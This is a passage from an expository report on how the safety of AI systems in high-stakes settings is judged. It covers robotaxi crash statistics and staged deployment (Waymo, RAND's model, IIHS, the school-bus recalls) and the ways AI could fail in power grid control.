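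Soon after Kalra and Paddock published their report, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested the simpler solution of counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal when software is driving. Kalra and Paddock's figures show how much time this would save.

| What testers count | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no event to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
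|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A large robotaxi fleet can drive 65 million miles in less than a year. But crashes are a good substitute for deaths only if the same share of them are fatal for robotaxis as for human drivers. In these figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. Suppose robotaxis had half as many crashes per mile, but one in 60 killed someone. They would cause about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles, about 45% more than human drivers. This could happen if the software were very good at avoiding bumps in slow traffic but sometimes failed to see pedestrians, who have no car to protect them. Injuries are probably a better guide than crashes, because they partly reflect severity and are still common enough to count.

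### Putting the evidence together

No single method is enough, so developers increasingly combine several in a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that a robotaxi is safe enough to carry passengers in one district in dry weather. Engineers divide this into smaller claims, for example that the car detects pedestrians at night and stops safely if a sensor fails, and give evidence for each. They should also list reasons to doubt each claim and respond to them.

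UL 4600, a standard for automated vehicles, sets out how to assess the case that a vehicle is safe but doesn't set a pass mark for safety. Waymo's approach covers the car's design, behaviour and operation in service, and includes a separate check of how credible the argument is, according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025).

A safety case can reveal gaps before anyone gets hurt. To write one, Uber would have had to explain who would catch its software's mistakes and show that a lone operator could watch the road for a whole shift. Its own records of operators using phones would have been evidence against that claim.

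But a well-organised argument can still rest on weak evidence, and the people who write it usually work for the company that wants to launch. One interviewee who uses safety cases told Song and colleagues that it was still hard to decide what "safe enough" means. Liu and colleagues criticise UL 4600 and other standards for concentrating on a vehicle's systems instead of its behaviour in traffic. That seems a little unfair to UL 4600, since a safety case could include the results of Liu and colleagues' own tests.

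Two interviewees also said that limits on time, equipment and development schedules can make a team test less or force it to accept known limitations. This is direct but anecdotal evidence that schedules affect safety work. Song and colleagues treat the problem mainly as one of budgeting and planning, and do not attribute it to competition.

### Power grids and drones

The rare event that matters most on a power grid is a large disturbance, such as several power plants failing at once. To show with 95% confidence that new control software causes a major blackout less than once in ten years, a utility would need to run it for 30 years without one. Utilities could pool their records, but their grids differ in layout and equipment, so one grid's record is only a partial guide to how the software would perform on another.

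Grid operators can't cause blackouts to collect data, so engineers must rely largely on simulated disturbances to train and test control software. The software may then learn the simulator's errors about how equipment behaves under stress. Records from real grids are also becoming less useful. The Idaho National Laboratory report *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) says that demand from data centres depends on computing activity instead of the weather or the time of day. Software trained on older demand patterns may therefore face conditions absent from its training data.

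Stewart and colleagues also describe vendors racing to put AI into their products, and warn that early adopters will suffer the consequences of poor versions. Large utilities can try these products on their own test systems, but small ones have less freedom to experiment. They suggest that high-consequence actions, such as automatically disconnecting equipment to protect it, may need a conventional fallback and manual control. If a fallback limits the damage the AI can do, the utility needs less proof that the AI never makes a mistake, but it must show that the fallback works.

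Armed drones are harder to test because an enemy changes the conditions on purpose. If a drone identifies its target correctly in 300 random trials, its error rate is probably below about 1%, by the rule of three. But an enemy who discovers what causes the errors can reproduce it with a decoy, a painted pattern or a jamming signal, and the error rate in battle may then approach 100%. Armies can have their own teams try to fool the drone before deployment, but those teams can test only the tricks they think of. Each success in combat also gives the enemy another chance to study the drone, so its good record becomes less reliable faster than a car's would.

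### Deploying in stages

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish before release how often self-driving cars will kill people, and that other methods may leave some uncertainty too. Part of the evidence will come only from deployment. They recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, and rules that regulators revise as they learn more.

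A company can launch under tight limits and relax them one at a time. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees described staggered releases with mileage targets. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a company can also switch its system off on particular stretches of road if monitoring after release reveals a problem. A small pilot limits the total harm an unsafe system can do, but each passenger and pedestrian still faces the same risk per mile.

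It is less clear how quickly the stages should grow. Bishop and colleagues, whose work Salako and Muhammad summarise, tie each stage to the driving record so far. That record gives a cautious estimate of the chance that the next stage will pass without a failure, and the estimate improves as safe miles accumulate.

In a simple version of staged deployment, a company that has driven *n* miles without a death assumes the worst plausible rate, 3/*n* deaths per mile. It limits the next stage to *n*/10 miles, which would cause an average of 0.3 deaths at that rate. Going from 10 million miles to 294 million this way takes 36 stages, or three years at one stage a month. Good evidence from simulation or supervised driving could justify a faster pace. But a rival that accepts an average of three deaths per stage, at the same assumed rate, can double its total mileage each month and pass 294 million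 miles in five months.

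## Do today's robotaxis show that early deployment pays off?

Growing slowly also does harm if a company's cars are already safer than human drivers, because every trip it puts off is one somebody takes in a more dangerous car. Nidhi Kalra, who had worked out how many miles a road test would need, tried to measure this harm in 2017 with her RAND colleague David Groves. Their result is the strongest argument for putting imperfect cars on the road.

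### The RAND model

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model of American road deaths over several decades, with and without self-driving cars. The user chooses how safe the cars are at launch, how fast they improve, how quickly people adopt them, whether people drive more as a result, and whether ordinary cars get safer in the meantime. Kalra and Groves assumed that the software learns from miles on the road, so widespread use makes it improve faster.

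Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the findings of researchers who compared three policies, which let autonomous cars onto the market once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Over 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years, it did so in every combination of conditions they tried.

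RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than humans go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People trust these cars more and adopt them in 30 years instead of 40, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

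Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and had worked on Google's project. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the research. A much cruder calculation gives nearly the same result, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting the researchers.

Suppose 40,000 people would die each year if humans did all the driving. The self-driving share of miles rises evenly from zero to 80% over 40 years, and the cars' safety advantage rises evenly from 10% to 90% over the first 15. The number of lives saved in a year is then

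40,000 × share of miles × safety advantage

Over 50 years, that adds up to 840,000. Waiting 20 years for cars that are 90% safer, which then take 30 years to be adopted, saves 432,000. RAND's totals are higher, partly because its scenario assumes Americans drive more, but in both calculations waiting loses about half the benefit.

### Changing the assumptions

The crude version makes it easy to see what happens if the launch goes worse than RAND supposed.

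| What happens | Lives saved over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Launch now with cars 10% safer than humans | 840,000 |
| Launch now with cars 20% more dangerous than humans | 831,000 |
| Launch now with cars twice as dangerous as humans | 807,000 |
| Launch a year later with cars 10% safer | 811,000 |
| Launch now, but a scandal sets everything back five years | 696,000 |
| Wait 20 years for cars 90% safer | 432,000 |

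In this table, unsafe early cars cause surprisingly few extra deaths because few are on the road before they improve. Cars that start out twice as dangerous as human drivers still kill about 8,300 more people than human drivers would have in the first eight years. The later gain comes entirely from the assumption that all the cars become 90% safer within 15 years. If the cars that start 20% more dangerous never improved and people kept buying them, they would cause 192,000 extra deaths instead of saving 831,000 lives. Even RAND's most permissive policy required cars to be better than human drivers, so its result doesn't support launching worse ones.

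A short delay that pushes back the whole path of adoption and improvement causes 29,000 more deaths per year of delay, about half of them more than 20 years after the launch. If adoption caught up by the fortieth year and engineers kept improving the cars in the meantime, a year's delay would cause only about 10,000 more deaths, close to the 9,000 caused by launching cars that are 20% more dangerous than human drivers.

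Kalra herself worried that a backlash against even a fairly safe car could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right time to deploy was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. In the table, a five-year setback does five times as much harm as a one-year delay, so an extra year of testing is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of such a setback by more than 20 percentage points. So far, though, the damage from scandals has been narrower than she feared. The Uber and Cruise crashes helped end those companies' programmes, but Waymo kept expanding in San Francisco after Cruise left.

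Applying the model to a real launch poses two larger difficulties. First, nobody can tell in advance whether a car has reached the 10% threshold, because confirming such a small improvement would take about 51 billion miles of driving. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure this. Second, the model covers a whole country's policy. When one firm waits a year, the country loses a year of progress only if no other firm has a safe car to offer. A firm with capable rivals therefore can't use RAND's figures to justify rushing.

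### Waymo's safety figures

Waymo cites the RAND research to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology, and it is the only operator that has published enough data to test the idea. Waymo reports on its safety page that by the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance.

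| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the standard Poisson method for counts of rare events, with the human rate taken as exact. They account for chance but not for an unfair comparison between Waymo and human drivers, which is the more serious worry with numbers this large.

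Waymo takes its human benchmark from police-reported crashes in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because dense districts have more crashes. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

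Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, and none of these areas gets much snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re accounted for the age of the cars in a study of insurance claims carried out with Waymo. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% against people driving recent models, so newer cars explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

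Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in a comparison covering 56.7 million miles. Over that distance, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The figure has since risen to 95%, on nearly five times the distance. Waymo changed its software many times in that period, which gives some reassurance that the early results weren't a chance result of one version.

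### What outsiders found

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, and some described events that were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and its company branding. They thought about 22% would have been reported.

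Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in almost 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Allowing only for random variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction could be roughly 60% to 76%. Injury crashes were reduced by 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

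The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means almost nothing because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result. The San Francisco figure is harder to dismiss. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, but IIHS counted minor crashes too and didn't weight its benchmark towards the busiest neighbourhoods. Both choices could reduce Waymo's measured advantage, and it isn't clear how much each contributes.

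IIHS had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures, and its judgments about what people would report are subjective. Still, a group with no stake in Waymo found a large reduction using a different method, which is reassuring.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes rather than their frequency. This requires no mileage data, so the study could include every company that reports to NHTSA. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead only about 12% as often as they were hit from behind, while human drivers do both equally often. Waymo's figures fit this pattern. Its injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the benchmark. Its rear-end injury crashes, where its cars have limited control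 over the driver behind, are only 48% below and now make up almost half of its injury crashes.

Jang also found a weakness in comparisons of injuries. About half of the driverless cars in the crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the first figure to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by just as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole benefit, although they probably explain some of the reduction in injuries.

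The companies write the crash descriptions, which can bias the results. Jang used a language model to classify, from the descriptions, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model's classification matched in only seven. Jang therefore relied on the damage records to establish which vehicle had struck the other.

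### Are there enough miles to judge deaths?

Today's robotaxis do not show that early deployment pays off. Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't report those crashes separately.

By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths would have to drive almost exactly Waymo's 271 million miles to begin to show that its death rate is no worse than the 2025 national average. With one death, it would have to drive about 430 million. The national rate is also the wrong comparison, because it includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's figures cover only city streets.

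There are so few deaths that how one or two are counted could decide whether the fatality rate looks better or worse than average. IIHS found no fatal crashes in the reports up to the end of 2024. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's usual method counts crashes regardless of fault, so a crash like this would count against it, although a better driver might have made no difference.

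The indirect evidence on deaths favors Waymo. Its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58, and it would be surprising if cars that avoided so many serious injuries killed people more often than human drivers do. In the company's simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a rare failure that mostly kills people instead of injuring them would barely show in any of these figures yet.

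### Was Waymo early?

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injuries on the streets where they drive. This is much weaker evidence that early deployment pays off, because Waymo did not deploy especially early. The project began at Google in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. That year, its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a driver. By 2024, they were driving about 39 million miles a year across Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. This looks more like the staged approach Kalra and Paddock recommended than a race to launch.

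Waymo is also the company that survived, so a fair test of early deployment would include those that gave up, such as Cruise and Uber, which had much worse experiences. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise's cars that people would probably have reported to the police, but it couldn't calculate their crash rate because it had no mileage data for them.

A good safety record over 271 million miles also can't show that Waymo's decision to launch in 2020 was justified at the time, because those miles hadn't been driven yet. Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether each version is ready and later checks that judgment against crash statistics, which is a sensible order.

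### The school buses

In American states such as Texas, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly drove past such buses, often after slowing down or stopping. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

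The fault apparently arrived with an update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. Such updates make it difficult to judge new software by miles driven on older versions. Waymo had completed 127 million driverless miles by September, but almost all of them came before the update and so could not have revealed the fault.

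Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November. A week later, an NHTSA official asked whether the company would keep its cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school, as the Austin district had requested (Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By 1 December, Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin since the start of the school year, according to a district spokesman in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. On 10 December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for the fault it had already tried to repair.

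Waymo's cars were still out at school time on 12 January 2026, when an empty one in Austin came upon a bus picking up children at about 7:55 a.m. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

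Five human drivers passed the same bus while it was stopped. That is a fair point in Waymo's defence, and without knowing how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus, nobody can say which is worse. But the software repair didn't address the whole problem, because the car had correctly stopped and a remote assistant overruled it. An assistant watching video from another state may be less able to judge the scene than the car is, and Waymo's system let that assistant's mistake set the car moving again.

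NHTSA reopened the matter on 6 November 2026 with a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents that investigators had identified took place after the date Waymo gave for finishing the repair. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. Both statements can be true if the first fix failed and a later change worked, and the query should help establish whether that happened.

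Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The violations therefore do not appear in its crash statistics. Judging a car by its average has this limit because a fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still repeat one dangerous mistake dozens of times.

Pausing would have done very little harm. Between the end of 2024 and June 2026, Waymo drove a little over 1.1 million miles a month in Austin. Waymo reports that human drivers there have 0.17 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, and that its own cars had none. Taking every Waymo in Austin off the road would therefore have led to about one more serious crash every five months. Taking them off only at the start and end of the school day, until engineers had tested the repair, would have led to a small fraction of that. The general argument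 against delay is about decades of driving in whole countries, and it doesn't justify letting the cars drive past school buses for another month.

Other faults have emerged as Waymo has expanded. NHTSA began an investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled the cars in June after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. Ramps mostly lead to freeways, which Waymo's published comparison with human drivers doesn't cover.

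### Avride and Tesla

Avride, a smaller company that works with Uber, had a worse start. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to brake for slow or stopped ones, and hit objects sticking out into the lane. One crash caused a minor injury. The Machine Record, a public register of robot accidents, reports that all 16 cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat.

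The record is harder to excuse because these were basic driving errors on ordinary streets, unlike the freak accident that exposed Cruise's fault, and the trained person whose job was to catch them did not prevent the crashes. NHTSA suggested that the cars might be too assertive and not competent enough. Avride said that its rate of incidents per mile had steadily fallen. In August, it recalled 223 vehicles because the software could change lanes or merge without leaving a safe distance, and it planned to update them all by the end of the month.

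Sixteen crashes could be many or few depending on the cars' mileage, and outsiders can't check Avride's claim without that figure. Keeping a monitor on board was still the right decision for software in this condition, since the errors would presumably have been more frequent or more serious without one.

Tesla's robotaxis are the hardest to assess. In October 2026, NHTSA began considering whether to grant a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The file covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs, the latter designed without a steering wheel. The evidence is three links to videos, and NHTSA (2026) lists no related crashes or injuries.

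An empty column in that file doesn't mean Tesla's robotaxis haven't crashed. Companies report crashes to NHTSA separately, under a standing order, but they don't have to report how far their cars drive. A crash total for Tesla would therefore lack a mileage figure to compare it with, as Avride's does. The miles customers have driven using Full Self-Driving can't supply that figure, because those customers were there to correct the car.

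### Who is expanding, and on what evidence?

| Operator | Size in 2026 | What outsiders can use to judge its safety |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Almost 4,000 cars | Crash reports, driverless miles by city, human benchmarks and downloadable data |
| Tesla | About 1,000 robotaxis | Crash reports, but no comparable mileage |
| Avride | 223 recalled cars | Crash reports, but no comparable mileage |
| Zoox (owned by Amazon) | Public service in Las Vegas | Crash reports, but no comparable mileage |

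Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data. Zoox had ten crashes in the IIHS sample that people would probably have reported, but that count can't be converted into a crash rate. China's main operators, including Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, run their domestic fleets outside NHTSA's reporting rules, so the American records don't show how safe those cars are.

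Waymo had driven 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and more than twice that nine months later. In October 2026, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo planned to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. At the present mileage per car, that fleet would drive about 250 million miles every three months, nearly as many as Waymo had driven in total by June 2026. That might be enough to answer the question about deaths within a year. It would also expose five times as many streets to any undiscovered fault, including streets in cities where Waymo has little history.

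Competition hasn't visibly changed Waymo's pace so far. eWeek reports that its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo had less competition in that period than before or since, because Cruise, its closest American competitor, stopped driving partway through and Tesla didn't launch its robotaxis until June 2025. After Tesla and Zoox had both begun carrying passengers, Waymo drove about 44 million miles in the five areas it reports on in the last quarter of 2025, and about 50 million in each of the next two quarters. Those totals leave out its newest cities, so they may understate its growth.

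The plan for 20,000 cars might be a response to Tesla, or it might just as easily be what any company would do with a working service and willing customers. There are too few public figures on Tesla, Zoox and Avride to show whether their pace has changed, let alone why. Of the four companies, Waymo could most easily take its time, because it has a long lead and a rich parent company, Alphabet. The others are trying to catch up, and Avride has no such parent.

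## How far does AI run power grids, and how could it fail there?

So far, AI has been used in running power grids mainly for the slower decisions. Engineers have long left those to people and the fastest ones to simple devices, because a grid's controls have to keep working through their own faults. Unlike a faulty robotaxi, which can usually stop at the roadside, a grid can't stop without cutting off the people who depend on it.

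### How a grid stays in balance

Power plants must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment, because the wires store almost none. Most large plants generate it with heavy machines that spin in step. Their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls. The frequency rises if supply exceeds demand. Stewart and colleagues note in their Idaho National Laboratory report on AI in utilities that American frequency typically stays between about 59.8 and 60.2 Hz and that a drop of 0.2 Hz is a major event.

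Operators must also keep voltage within limits, often within 5% of its intended value. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the lines and the equipment without doing useful work. Voltage rises when equipment supplies reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it. A lightly loaded line supplies reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when little power is flowing.

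When a tree touches a line, a protective relay detects the fault and triggers a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, typically within about a tenth of a second. If the frequency falls, power plants automatically feed more steam or water to their turbines within seconds, and batteries can respond even faster. A central program then adjusts the plants' output every few seconds to bring the frequency back to normal. Operators act over minutes by starting reserve plants, switching lines and phoning neighbouring grid operators.

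| Time available | What usually acts | What AI does there in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protective relays | Vendors offer software that adjusts relay settings, with little public evidence of its use |
| Seconds | Automatic controls on plants and batteries | Software manages fleets of batteries and other devices, and researchers test learned emergency controls |
| Minutes | Operators in a control room | Assistants sort alarms and outage reports, and some software reroutes local power |
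| Hours to days | Planners who schedule plants and repairs | Programs forecast demand, sunshine, wind and equipment failures |

Most of the fast work on the grid was therefore automatic long before machine learning. Unlike a machine-learning system, a conventional relay follows rules that an engineer wrote, so the engineer can say in advance what it should do at a given current. Such devices still go wrong. In February 2025, a malfunction in protection electronics and software disconnected a high-voltage line in Chile, and more than 90% of the country's people lost power.

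### Mostly forecasts and advice

*AI for the Grid*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators said they used AI for planning or for managing equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises. Use has probably grown since, but *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) still described forecasting and choosing which equipment to maintain as the typical tasks. Uneven results and results that nobody can audit were holding back wider use.

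The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, has piloted an assistant called Genie for managing outages, which can include plants or lines taken out of service for planned repairs. Operators had to read many free-form reports, often under time pressure, to judge how each outage would affect the grid. According to Stewart and colleagues, Genie picks out the key facts, matches them with weather and equipment data, and explains the likely effect in plain language, but the operator still decides what to do. The vendor's page, OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, lists CAISO among the organisations that shared their experience of such tools at an engineering conference in 2026.

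EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, has a tool that ranks control-room alarms and answers questions about them (EPRI, 2026). ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, takes a similar approach, using machine learning to provide forecasts and recommendations that help operators decide faster (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025).

AI that advises grid operators is safer than AI that controls the grid because a person can reject its advice. But if an assistant leaves a vital fact out of its summary or puts a serious alarm at the bottom of the list, the operator may never look at the original and so may not notice the mistake.

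### Where software acts by itself

The best-known report of AI acting on a grid comes from Louisiana, where the utility Entergy uses AI to predict from smart-meter data which transformers are about to fail. Stewart and colleagues write that the system has "reportedly" prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes, about 90 minutes per outage, by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults.

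This description combines two different jobs. One is advising people, as when software identifies a weak transformer and a crew replaces it. The other is controlling the grid, as when software opens and closes switches to send power around a fault. Utilities have used conventional programs to do that for years. The figures come from a trade article and don't separate the two jobs, so they don't show how many outages AI prevented by acting on its own.

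Companies also use software to run large numbers of home batteries, car chargers and thermostats together as "virtual power plants". The software decides when each device should draw or supply power, and no person could approve all those decisions. According to CSIS, the US Department of Energy projects that virtual power plants could meet 10% to 20% of peak demand by 2030. Itron, which makes smart meters, is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. The processors could, for example, adjust local voltage without waiting for a central computer.

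Adaptive protection, in which software changes relay settings as grid conditions change, would bring AI into the fastest layer of grid control. Stewart and colleagues name a Google product, Tapestry's Grid Aware, as a commercial example, but a product can be listed on a vendor's website without being used to protect power lines. Verdantix, a firm of industry analysts, says in its *Market Insight* that the use of AI in real-time autonomous control is still limited because of security, regulation and operational risk.

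Outsiders therefore know of very little AI that runs any important part of a grid without human approval. Poor records could be part of the reason. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could work out afterwards what information an AI system had used or why it had acted as it did. If that is right, investigators might struggle to tell whether AI had contributed to a blackout. The Idaho laboratory has begun to compare how vendors add AI to the main types of control software, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*. The comparison should at least show what utilities are being offered.

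### What the simulator left out

Researchers who want AI to control a grid often use reinforcement learning. The program tries actions on a simulated grid and receives a score for each result, such as points for steady voltage and penalties for cutting off customers. After many attempts, it favours the actions that scored well. A project at PNNL, a US government laboratory, applied this method to emergency control in real time. The resulting controller may do very well in the situations the simulator produced, but its training provides little evidence of how it will behave in others.

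A broken sensor could mislead an AI controller. Stewart and colleagues point out that in some grid data a zero means the sensor is offline, which an experienced engineer knows. Simulated data usually has no gaps or faulty readings, so a controller trained only on such data may respond to a zero from a failed voltage sensor as if the voltage had collapsed, and switch on equipment to raise it. If the real voltage was normal, it would then be too high, and nearby generators may disconnect to protect themselves.

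The unfamiliar condition may also be real. The standard remedy for a sudden shortage of power is to disconnect some customers, and a controller trained mostly on shortages might learn to do this in any grid emergency. If the emergency were caused by high voltage, disconnecting customers would tend to make it worse, because the lines would carry less power and the voltage would rise further. Europe had its first blackout caused by high voltage in April 2025, so a simulator based only on earlier European blackouts would have contained no example.

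Even in familiar conditions, a simulator is only roughly right. Stewart and colleagues put the combined inaccuracies at around 10%, which in a predicted voltage would be twice the usual 5% tolerance. Engineers can reduce these errors by comparing the simulator with records from the real grid, but, as with cars, the most dangerous events have the fewest records.

The report recommends that AI return control to people or to simple rules when its confidence is low, much as an autopilot hands over to a pilot. Handing over to a person is sensible for a decision that can wait ten minutes, but nearly useless for a process that can collapse in 20 seconds, where the fallback has to be automatic. The handover also depends on the AI detecting unfamiliar conditions, and neural networks can be wrong while reporting high confidence.

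Stewart and colleagues also suggest introducing new tools cautiously, in stages. The AI first makes recommendations that nobody acts on, then ones that operators approve, and takes control of specific functions only after meeting clear criteria. Their example criterion, that 99% of recommendations are correct, is far too lenient for fast control. A program that adjusts power plants every four seconds makes 21,600 decisions a day, and at 99% accuracy 216 would be wrong. Many of those errors might be harmless, so a better test would count dangerous errors separately.

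### A fast answer that breaks a limit

Grid software regularly calculates how much each power plant should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading lines or pushing voltage outside its limits. Engineers call this the optimal power flow problem. Solving it in full for a large grid takes a lot of computing, so researchers have trained neural networks on solved examples to estimate the answer much faster.

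A small average error can be dangerous here because the cheapest plan often lies exactly at a limit. Suppose a city gets cheap power over two identical lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW. Operators normally plan for the sudden loss of any one line, so the two together should carry no more than 1,000 MW. The cheapest safe plan sends exactly 1,000 MW, half on each line.

Suppose the neural network's answer is 10% too high. Each line carries 550 MW, little more than half its capacity, so nothing looks wrong. Then one line fails, and the other must carry 1,100 MW. It heats up and sags, and operators may have only minutes to reduce the flow before it touches a tree or its relay disconnects it. An answer 10% too low would be safe but more expensive. If errors in both directions are equally likely, about half the neural network's answers in this situation will exceed the limit.

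The remedy is to check the answer against the physical equations before using it, which is usually quicker than solving the whole problem. Stewart and colleagues describe designs in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based program checks it. If the proposal fails, the software has to start again, and in an emergency it may run out of time. The check also needs to cover the loss of each important line and use correct data about which lines are in service. With both in place, this is probably the easiest of the three dangers to control, because engineers already know the equations the answer must satisfy.

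### When 100,000 batteries switch together

Checking each device separately doesn't prevent a failure that arises only when many devices do the same thing. Suppose a grid has 30 GW of generators running at 50 Hz, and 100,000 home batteries on it use the same software. Each battery can charge at 5 kW. The software predicts that electricity will become cheaper at two o'clock, and all the batteries start charging in the same second. Demand rises by 500 MW.

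At first, the extra energy comes from the motion of the spinning machines. Engineers measure this reserve with the inertia constant, *H*, the number of seconds the machines could supply their full rated power from their motion alone. If *H* is 4 seconds and the machines' total rating, *S*, is 30 GW, they store *H* × *S* = 120 gigajoules.

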